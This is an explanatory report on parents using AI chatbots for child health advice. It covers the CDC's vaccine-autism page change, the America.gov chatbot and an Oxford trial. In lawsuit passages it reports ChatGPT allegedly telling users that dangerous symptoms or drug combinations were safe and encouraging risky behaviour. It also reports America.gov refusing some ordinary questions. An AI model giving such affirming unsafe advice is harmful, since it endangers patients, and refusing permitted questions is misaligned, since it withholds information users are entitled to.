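This usually helps parents, because government sites did well in the older audits of children's health advice. But a government agency can also change what many parents read by editing a single page, even if those parents never visit it. If the new text is wrong, the AI model may not correct it, since Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that language models do much worse when all the pages they work from are wrong.

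### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

On 19 November 2025 the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. The page had previously stated that studies had shown no link between the two. The new text reads "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports. The CDC also called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" and accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

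CDC officials told reporters that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, had devised the change without consulting the relevant staff, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later told the New York Times that he had personally ordered it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the new text cited no new research.

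The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page, with an asterisk. According to a note at the bottom, it remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor who had backed Kennedy's appointment. The rest of the page contradicted the heading. A parent would get opposite answers depending on whether software copied the heading or the text below it, and either answer might omit the asterisk. Other government pages about autism and vaccines had not changed by the following afternoon, so the answer could also depend on which official page the software fetched.

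HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon called the edit a "common-sense update" and argued that studies had not definitively ruled out a link. He did not respond when KFF Health News asked him for a specific study showing a link, according to its article *What To Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism*.

Guts and Growth's *CDC Website Changed to Include False Claims About Autism and Vaccines* (2025) reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics and more than 40 other medical, health and patient groups condemned the change in a joint statement. Several autism organisations also objected, and health officials in Illinois, New York and Hawaii rejected the new claim, according to Black Enterprise's *Health Leaders Criticize CDC Website Change* (2025). Cassidy wrote that it was wrong and irresponsible to say that vaccines cause autism. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that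 Kennedy founded, welcomed the new page.

### What the studies show

The idea that the MMR vaccine causes autism comes from a fraudulent 1998 study that was later retracted. Susan Kressly, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said that researchers in seven countries had since done more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people and found no link. Autism is no more common among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated ones.

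Researchers took the idea that vaccines cause autism seriously when it spread around 2000, according to Helen Tager-Flusberg, a psychologist who has studied autism since the 1970s. The evidence since then points to genes and development before birth. Premature birth and older parents are among the known risk factors. Parents often notice the first signs of autism in a child's second year, soon after several vaccinations, which makes it easy to blame the vaccines.

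The statement that studies "have not ruled out" a link between vaccines and autism is true only in the sense that it would be true of almost anything, including everyday foods. A study can show that a vaccine doesn't raise the rate of autism by more than some small amount, and larger studies can make that amount smaller, but none can show that the increase is exactly zero. But a parent is likely to read the statement as a sign that scientists are still undecided.

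Alison Singer, a co-founder of the Autism Science Foundation and the mother of an autistic adult, worried that new mothers who don't know the research would decide to wait until the government had finished studying the question. Many parents may be open to such doubt. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that in April 2025, 61% of parents had heard the claim that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism, and that most people were unsure about it.

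It isn't clear whether the new page has reduced vaccination. The closest precedent is the 2012 Italian court ruling, which also gave the claim official backing, and vaccination fell afterward.

### Have AI answers changed too?

Researchers do not seem to have published a test of what chatbots or AI Overviews said about vaccines and autism, and which pages they cited, before and after the CDC's edit. The available evidence is indirect, and it suggests that general chatbots would mostly not adopt the new wording.

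*Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths, presenting each myth in two ways, one of them as a convinced believer would. The models rejected the myths every time, and medical experts found no substantial misinformation in the answers. The believer's version made the answers more complex and harder to read, though believers are the people who most need a clear answer. The experts judged the content of the answers, so their ratings can't show how a model would respond if a search returned the CDC's new page.

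Models learn about vaccines from a huge amount of text, most of it older than the edit. A chatbot that answers without looking anything up would miss the new page, while one that searches the web could find it along with pages that contradict it.

Chatbots also seem to use government pages less than one might expect. EMARKETER's *AI chatbots answer health queries* reports a count of 5,472 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity in August 2025, in which the most common health sources were publishers such as the Mayo Clinic and Healthline. The count comes from Outcomes Rocket, a marketing firm, but Agnoli and colleagues found a similar leaning towards health publishers in AI Overviews. They counted this as a weakness, but it offers some protection when official sources change. The protection is only partial because health publishers may themselves rely on the CDC. Parents who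 ask what the CDC recommends will also still get the CDC's view, as they should.

The riskiest answer may be one meant to be fair to both sides. Chatbots already soften well-supported official advice. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* compared their answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care. The panel recommends counselling to support breastfeeding, but one chatbot's answer made the value of counselling depend partly on the mother's own goals. Answers like this were common. If a chatbot treated the CDC's new wording in the same way, it might tell a parent that most studies find no link but the government considers the question open, and then suggest asking a doctor. Each part of that answer would be accurate, but the parent could still wrongly conclude that the evidence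 is unsettled.

Advice to see a doctor doesn't fix this. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) measures whether AI search tools endorse claims planted on web pages. It sensibly counts an answer that recommends a treatment as an endorsement, even when the answer includes a general warning to consult a professional.

### A chatbot that uses only government sources

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, led its development, with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. For now it only answers questions, but the administration wants it to become the main way for Americans to use federal services.

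Like the Chinese HPV chatbot, America.gov keeps out rumours from the rest of the web. It also leaves out sources that could correct a mistake on a government page, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics or a foreign health service.

Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked America.gov 37 health questions within a day of its launch. Its answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. One would expect a system that can draw on both good and bad official pages to give a mix of right and wrong answers, but 37 questions from one person aren't enough to establish how often it is wrong.

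One of its better answers was about the number of childhood vaccines. In August, President Donald Trump had claimed that the United States was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. America.gov answered that the country did not require 72 shots and that the CDC provides guidance for clinicians. It added that CDC materials had described protecting children against 14 diseases before the age of two, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. The chatbot could contradict the president with his own government's documents because accurate ones were still available.

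The US government's new AI chatbot gave inconsistent answers. Legum reports that on the morning of the launch it correctly answered that grocery prices had not fallen sharply under Trump, refused the same question in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by evening. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that it answered some users who asked about the 2020 election and refused others. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) notes speculation that the administration had interfered.

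These refusals were about politics and prices, and there is no sign that anyone altered an answer about vaccines. But they show that a chatbot's behaviour can change quickly and that the change would be hard to prove. When the CDC edited its page, journalists could compare the old and new text within hours. If two parents get different answers from a chatbot, they can't easily tell whether somebody changed it or whether its wording just varies between responses.

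### Kennedy's case for a second opinion

On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy told a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) movement that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He said it would free people from "medical tyranny", because officials could no longer tell them to trust the experts. As an example, he said that if someone tells you a vaccine will prevent infection, or that you need it to protect your grandmother, AI may tell you that it doesn't.

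A careful chatbot's answer would depend on the vaccine. COVID-19 vaccines protect much better against severe illness than against infection, so the chatbot would agree with part of what Kennedy said. It would also tell a parent that two doses of MMR prevent nearly all measles infections.

Letting patients check what they hear has some merit. The Turkish father who corrected his doctor about a vaccine's ingredients was right to do so. But Kennedy claimed that AI would weaken the authority of medical experts in general, and several specialists thought he had misunderstood the technology.

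*RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, who said that AI gathers the medical literature, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". Emanuel said of Kennedy, "He wants AI to mimic what he says." Robert Wachter, of the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI would give patients more insight into their health, but expected it mostly to support what doctors recommend, not the contrarian views that Kennedy often favours. The study of eleven vaccine myths supports Wachter's expectation.

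Emily Hilliard, a spokeswoman for HHS, replied that Emanuel had described "one narrow use" of AI. She said Kennedy wanted people to use AI to understand their own health data, compare it with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors. This aim is much more modest than the one in his speech, and few doctors would object to it.

Some of Kennedy's allies objected for other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the summit's sponsors, who paid up to $300,000 each, and many sponsors got spots on panels. Robert Malone, a scientist who has cast doubt on mRNA vaccines and until recently sat on one of Kennedy's vaccine panels, called it "classic pay-to-play" and complained that the summit had left out the physicians, patients and advocates at the core of the movement. Glenn Cohen, a bioethicist at Harvard Law School who is not a MAHA figure, was surprised that someone so suspicious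 of the food industry did not see that AI companies' incentives might also diverge from the public good.

A second opinion is useful only if its source is independent of the first. A general chatbot is a reasonably independent check on one doctor, since it draws on far more than that doctor's knowledge, but it will usually agree with the medical profession. America.gov can be independent of the profession but not of the government, so a parent who uses it to check the CDC's claim about autism may just get the CDC's claim again.

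### Where parents can find other advice

American parents could once treat the CDC's childhood vaccine schedule as the national standard. KFF Health News' *Kennedy’s Take on Vaccine Science Fractures Cohesive National Public Health Strategies* describes states and medical societies breaking with federal recommendations and rushing to issue their own. Even before the CDC changed its autism page, the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Where to find accurate vaccine information amidst the CDC’s ongoing collapse* (2025) warned reporters that they could no longer trust the agency on vaccines.

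The divide widened in January 2026, when the CDC shortened its list of vaccines recommended for all children. It dropped the flu and COVID-19 vaccines, among others, but kept MMR and polio, according to Axios' *Trump's vaccine changes pit doctors against the government* (2026). In August, Trump signed another order on childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link.

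The American Academy of Pediatrics is the most obvious alternative for American parents, and some state health departments now publish their own advice. Parents can also look at health agencies abroad, and Google's featured snippets already show Americans a good deal of advice from Britain's National Health Service. Foreign vaccine schedules are more useful for judging whether a vaccine is safe than for deciding when an American child should have it, because countries differ in which vaccines they use and at what age.

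Many Americans have already changed whom they trust for vaccine advice. In a January 2026 KFF poll, only 44% of adults had at least some confidence in federal health agencies to make recommendations about the childhood vaccine schedule. A University of Pennsylvania survey reported by TribLive (2025) found that when the CDC and the American Medical Association disagree about vaccines, people are more likely to trust the association. Parents trust paediatricians most of all.

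Simple vaccine questions are harder for a chatbot to answer when there are several official schedules. If a parent asks which vaccines a one-year-old needs, the answer may now depend on the state and on whose recommendations the family's doctor follows, and the parent may mention neither. Disagreement between official bodies also makes it easier for parents to choose the advice they already agree with. In a poll that Axios cites, a quarter of parents thought the CDC recommended too many vaccines. Those parents can now find a government page that supports leaving some out, and parents who want the full schedule can also find official support.

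## Why do people go wrong with a good chatbot, and what helps?

A parent who asks which vaccines a one-year-old needs, without saying where the family lives, may get a correct schedule for the wrong state. The problem lies in the conversation, even though the chatbot's information is accurate. An Oxford trial measured how much accuracy is lost in conversation by testing the same chatbots on their own and with members of the public using them.

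### The same chatbots with and without people

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best action for each, using a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario.

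The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Command R+ (which could search the web), or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose one of the five steps, and named the conditions they had considered. Each group judged 600 cases.

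The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, which did much better alone than with people.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentioned one during a conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | Under 35% | Under 35% | Under 35% |
| Chatbot alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
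| Participant chose the right course of action | Under 45% | Under 45% | Under 45% |

People who used their usual methods instead of a chatbot named about 0.6 relevant conditions per case on average, compared with between 0.4 and 0.5 in the chatbot groups, and they were more likely to name one of the serious conditions. The groups didn't differ significantly in what they decided to do. About 43% of all the choices were right, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Levine and Mehrotra had found earlier that searching the web didn't improve people's judgment of urgency either.

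The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) blames the chatbots' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. That fits the results on urgency, where the chatbots were wrong in more than four cases out of ten when tested alone, though the scale was strict and choosing urgent primary care over an emergency department could count as an error. But the chatbots alone almost always named a relevant condition, so inaccuracy can't explain why so few users named one.

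### Where the information gets lost

The chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole case and about 69% of the time when talking to a participant. After these conversations, at most about a third of participants named a relevant condition.

The drop from 95% to 69% seems largely due to missing facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in seven of these, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but never did in the other nine.

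The drop from 69% to a third happened after the chatbot had already mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Participants then named an average of 1.3 conditions, and 39% of those were right. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants did hardly better than chance.

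The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two conversations, a chatbot started with the right answer and added wrong ones after the person gave more details. One chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

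Some participants mostly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how the chatbot could respond. Others steered the conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes.

The usual tests of chatbots miss these problems. In several cases, a chatbot scored more than 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, better than the real people. Their scores for each scenario did little to predict which ones real people would find hard. For the same reason, most audits of chatbots on child health probably overstate how well parents would do.

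The three chatbots in the trial are now out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users would also do better. Newer models could ask better questions, but a person could still choose the wrong suggestion from a better list.

### The feverish baby again

The parent of a five-week-old with a temperature of 38.2°C could run into both problems. If the parent gives the temperature but not the baby's age, the chatbot lacks the fact that makes the fever urgent. A narrow question such as "Could it be teething?" makes things worse, because the reply may be mostly about teething.

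A parent can also give the baby's age, get a good reply and misread it. Suppose the chatbot lists a cold, a reaction to a recent vaccination and a serious bacterial infection, then adds that a baby this young needs to see a doctor straight away. A parent whose older child has a cold may settle on that explanation and treat the advice to see a doctor as something chatbots always say.

The trial may understate how often parents leave out facts, because its participants had every symptom written in front of them. They also imagined being the patient. The researchers first wrote the scenarios in the third person, which is closer to a parent's position, but changed this after small pilot studies. But participants got £2.25 for judging imaginary cases, and the parent of a sick baby has much more reason to answer questions carefully and read to the end.

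### Why a wrong answer is hard to spot

Many participants in the Oxford trial ignored correct suggestions. People can make this mistake, or the opposite one of relying on a chatbot uncritically, because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people can tell the difference. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public, including one from the parent of a three-month-old with a cough. GPT-3, an older model than those behind ChatGPT, answered each question. Four doctors rated 56% of its answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate.

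About 100 people then each read ten questions with answers written by a doctor or by GPT-3, without knowing which. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that people judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
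| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers on the first three measures, and the less accurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They were about equally willing to follow all three kinds. In a separate experiment, participants were right about half the time when they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were fairly confident in their guesses whether or not they were correct.

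The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors, because HealthTap's answers are short and hurried, and some contain typos. A good conversation with a paediatrician would probably score much higher. The "less accurate" group also included answers that the doctors had mostly marked as "maybe" correct, so many weren't plainly wrong. And the participants were adults imagining they had asked the question, not parents with a sick child. Still, the result fits the study of chatbots' answers about fever, in which relatives of child patients, unlike doctors, gave similar ratings to every quality they judged.

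One likely reason a bad chatbot answer is convincing is that chatbots write clearly, and text that is easy to follow can feel true. Participants rated their understanding of the AI answers, accurate or not, at about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the doctors' answers. The two kinds of answer were about the same length and did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula, so people may have been responding to tidier sentences.

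A confident tone probably has a similar effect. One participant in the Oxford trial justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since the chatbots that answered psychiatric cases were highly confident even when they underestimated an emergency.

People using a chatbot also see fewer competing sources, which could be why people without one were better at naming conditions in the Oxford trial. But the scenarios described common illnesses, so the people without a chatbot may have relied on what they already knew. The trial can't distinguish between these two explanations.

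Some people are careful. Half of the parents in the Lurie survey said they always double-checked AI advice, and the mothers whom Savaş and colleagues interviewed often preferred a doctor when symptoms were severe or persistent. One person in the Oxford trial withheld a symptom to see whether the chatbot's suggestions would fit it, which was a clever check but gave the chatbot less information.

### Reports of harm

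Most of the evidence that relying on a chatbot has harmed people comes from individual cases. The case report *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who used ChatGPT to assess symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can come before a stroke. ChatGPT's assessment was wrong, and the patient's treatment was significantly delayed.

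In 2026, several people sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. The plaintiffs have yet to prove their allegations, and the cases all concern adults.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, he spent months asking ChatGPT about worsening symptoms. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it allegedly replied that this was "not something dangerous". It also allegedly called his staying at home "a form of worship" and urged him to stay in his recliner. In July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. Doctors told him that sitting still for so long had probably made it worse. In *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, one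 of the groups representing him, Winters says he had serious symptoms for six weeks.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. The company added that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model Winters used.

The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in May 2025, also sued. According to CBS News, they allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine Xanax, an anti-anxiety medicine, with kratom, a supplement. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour for months. In October the parents of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued over her death, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO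 Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). They claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures.

If the allegations about Winters and Nelson are true, they show a risk that audits would miss, because both men allegedly used ChatGPT for months and audits usually grade single replies. However, plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a few lawsuits can't show how common such harm is. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every week. With that many users, even a very low rate of serious harm would produce many cases.

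### A three-year-old in Hangzhou

There does not seem to be a lawsuit or published case report about a young child harmed because a parent followed a chatbot's medical advice. The closest case comes from a newspaper in Hangzhou, China. *3岁男童咳嗽咳喘 妈妈根据AI判断拒做检查 两天后拖成重症肺炎* (俞, 沈 and colleagues, August 2026) reported a paediatrician's account of a three-year-old boy with asthma who had begun to cough and wake at night.

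The boy's mother assumed his asthma had flared up. She typed "allergy", "asthma", "cough" and "night-time coughing and wheezing" into an AI tool, which diagnosed an acute asthma attack within seconds. It recommended inhaled medicine and said she could keep watching him once the symptoms eased. She took him to a hospital to get the medicine.

The paediatrician, Li Lan, listened to the boy's chest, heard signs of pneumonia and recommended an X-ray. His mother refused, saying his attacks were always like this and X-rays weren't good for him. Li prescribed two days of inhaled medicine and told her to come back at once if anything changed. Two days later the boy had a fever and was struggling to breathe. Scans and blood tests showed severe pneumonia in both lungs, caused by a common virus and a bacterial infection, and the hospital admitted him.

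This boy did see a doctor, but the AI's answer seems to have done harm by agreeing with what his mother already thought, which made the doctor's diagnosis easier to reject. The parents in Milanaik's experiment also trusted a doctor less when search results pointed to a different illness. Li told the newspaper that parents often pick out the symptoms that fit their own guess, and the AI's reply then strengthens it.

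The article relies on the doctor's account and doesn't name the AI tool. The mother might have refused the X-ray anyway, since she had seen the boy's asthma many times. It is also hard to know how much the two-day delay mattered. Li thought the illness would have been less severe if the mother had listened earlier. That is plausible for the bacterial infection, but a virus can get worse quickly in a small child even with good care.

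### The rules for health chatbots

A doctor who gives careless advice can lose their licence, and patients can sue for malpractice. The equivalent for a chatbot is unclear. According to The Next Web, a court could see a chatbot as a defective product, a negligent adviser, or a tool that the user misused. No court had settled the question when Winters sued.

Winters accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practising medicine without authorisation. His lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician, and they want OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors judge it safe. The parents of the woman with epilepsy make a similar claim about unlicensed practice (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*), as does a man who says ChatGPT's advice led to a mental health crisis (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice,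 leading to mental health crisis*). States wrote their licensing laws with people in mind, so it's hard to predict how judges will apply them to software.

US medical device rules depend largely on a product's intended use. Software offered for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a device, and regulators may then want evidence that it works. A company has a stronger case that the rules don't apply if it describes its chatbot as a source of general information. OpenAI's statement that people should not use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment therefore matters legally as well as medically. European Union rules also depend on the purpose the manufacturer states. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 489, forbids AI products to imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. None of these rules guarantees that a chatbot will answer a parent's medical question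 safely.

Companies can also weaken their own disclaimers. OpenAI says ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, but it invites people to upload their health records. A parent could reasonably conclude that a product built to read medical records is meant for medical questions.

### Chatbots that ask questions

The Oxford trial suggests that chatbots would work better if they asked for the facts they need. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues argue that chatbots for the public will need the same skill. For a baby with a fever, asking the baby's age would prevent the worst mistake.

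Newer chatbots already do some of this, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues found when they let six models answer freely. But that test had no real patients, so it can't show whether people would answer the questions or make better decisions as a result. A fair test would randomly assign parents to either a chatbot that must ask questions before advising or an ordinary one.

Parents can also supply the missing facts by storing medical records in the chatbot. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records* reports that OpenAI announced a feature for this in July 2026. The chatbot could then use details such as a child's asthma or last vaccination without the parent having to remember them. This could also cause mistakes if the account holds the parent's records and the question is about the child.

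Questions and records don't help a parent who misreads the reply. A chatbot could put the most urgent instruction in the first sentence and the possible causes later, which would give the parent less to choose between. Bean and colleagues expect large benefits from conveying information to users better, but their trial didn't compare styles of reply.

### Warnings

Warnings are easy to add and companies already use them, but the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a simple label protects people from bad answers. They randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor helped by an AI. The labels had little effect overall. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in the less accurate ones.

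These labels named a source but included no warning that the answer might be wrong, so adding one could work better. But a warning that appears under every answer can't help a parent decide which answer to doubt. Parents can check their child against more specific advice, such as the temperature at which a baby under three months needs to see a doctor. Google's AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy seldom included even general advice to consult a professional.

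### Limiting the chatbot's sources

Parents like the idea of a chatbot that draws only on material from doctors. Lau, Kupiec and Livermore (2025), in *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, surveyed British families of children with rheumatological conditions such as juvenile arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the body. The 36 parents gave a median rating of 3 out of 5 for how likely they were to use ChatGPT to help manage their child's condition, and 4 for a specialised chatbot designed by health professionals. Twenty-one parents preferred the specialised chatbot, 13 rated the two equally and two preferred ChatGPT.

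Parents were rating a specialised chatbot that hadn't been built yet. The families had already shown interest in the project to build it, and only 14 of the parents had used any AI tool. The survey shows that doctors' involvement would make parents more willing to use a chatbot, but it can't show that the chatbot would give better advice.

Good sources also don't make up for a poor exchange between the user and the chatbot. Command R+ could look things up online, but its users did no better than the others in the Oxford trial. In Lau and colleagues' workshop, families noticed that ChatGPT's explanations could be too confusing unless the question included the child's age. A chatbot that used only a hospital's own pages would have the same problem, but like the Chinese HPV chatbot, it would be less likely to pass on a rumour.

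### Doctors asking what parents have read

Parents rarely mention their online searches to doctors, but many would like to discuss them. *Parental Perspectives on Communication from Health Care Providers following a Newborn Diagnosis* reports interviews with parents of babies born with cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm a baby infected before birth. These parents wanted their doctors to name trustworthy websites and answer questions that their online reading raised. They also wanted simple written answers to common questions to share with relatives.

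The parents also felt that most paediatricians didn't know much about the condition. A doctor who asks what a parent has read may have to admit that the parent has read more. Asking could still be useful, because the doctor can examine the child and judge whether the information applies.

One suggestion from Lau and colleagues' workshop was to let doctors see a record of the questions families had asked the chatbot. This would spare parents from having to raise the subject and show the doctor which facts they had left out. But some parents might stop asking embarrassing questions if they knew the doctor would read them.

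The Hangzhou case shows the limits of this remedy. Li knew what the AI had advised because the mother read it out to her, but she still couldn't change the mother's mind. Parents who bring AI advice to a doctor at least give the doctor a chance to correct it. Parents in the Chinese HPV trial consulted health professionals far more often when they had the chatbot, but it isn't known whether those conversations changed their decisions.

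### Teaching people to ask better questions

There is little evidence that training would help much. Elsweiler and colleagues tried to teach better search habits through the design of a search page, with little success. Even medical training may not be enough. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

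Still, the Oxford conversations suggest some habits that are easy to try. A parent could begin by telling the chatbot the child's age, the symptoms, how long they have lasted, and any medicines or recent vaccinations. An open question ("What could this be, and what would make it an emergency?") allows a more useful reply than "Is this just a cold?". Parents could also ask the chatbot what else it needs to know. These habits are sensible guesses, and nobody has shown that teaching them leads to better decisions about children.

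### When the alternative is no advice at all

Many parents who ask a chatbot would not otherwise be talking to a doctor. *Real-World Use and Expert-Guided Optimization*, a study of an AI assistant for children's health, points out that parents' worries often arise outside clinic hours and that many places have too few paediatricians. One parent in Lau and colleagues' survey wrote, "Any help is better than no help." Another knew that doctors didn't have time for all the family's questions.

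The Oxford trial offers some support for this view. People using a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people using their usual methods, so a parent who would otherwise search the web probably loses little by asking a chatbot. A parent who could ring a nurse has more to lose, because the nurse will ask the baby's age and take it into account. For families who can't afford a visit, a chatbot's value depends on whether it recognises the few cases where the child must be seen anyway.

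Chatbots can also prompt people to seek care sooner. In TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* (2026), a family credits ChatGPT with getting a man's stroke treated. Like parents, the family was dealing with someone else's symptoms. Bean and colleagues also cite a 2023 *Independent* article about a child with chronic pain whom ChatGPT diagnosed after 17 doctors had failed to find the cause.

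These stories have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because newspapers don't report the many times a chatbot suggested a rare disease that the child didn't have. But the second story is believable. Unlike the Oxford participants who left out facts the chatbot needed, a parent who has taken a child to 17 doctors has plenty of detail to give, and there is time to check the suggestion.

*AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, August 2026) argued that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. So if a chatbot suggests a diagnosis nobody has considered, it makes sense for the parent to check with a doctor before treating the child for it.
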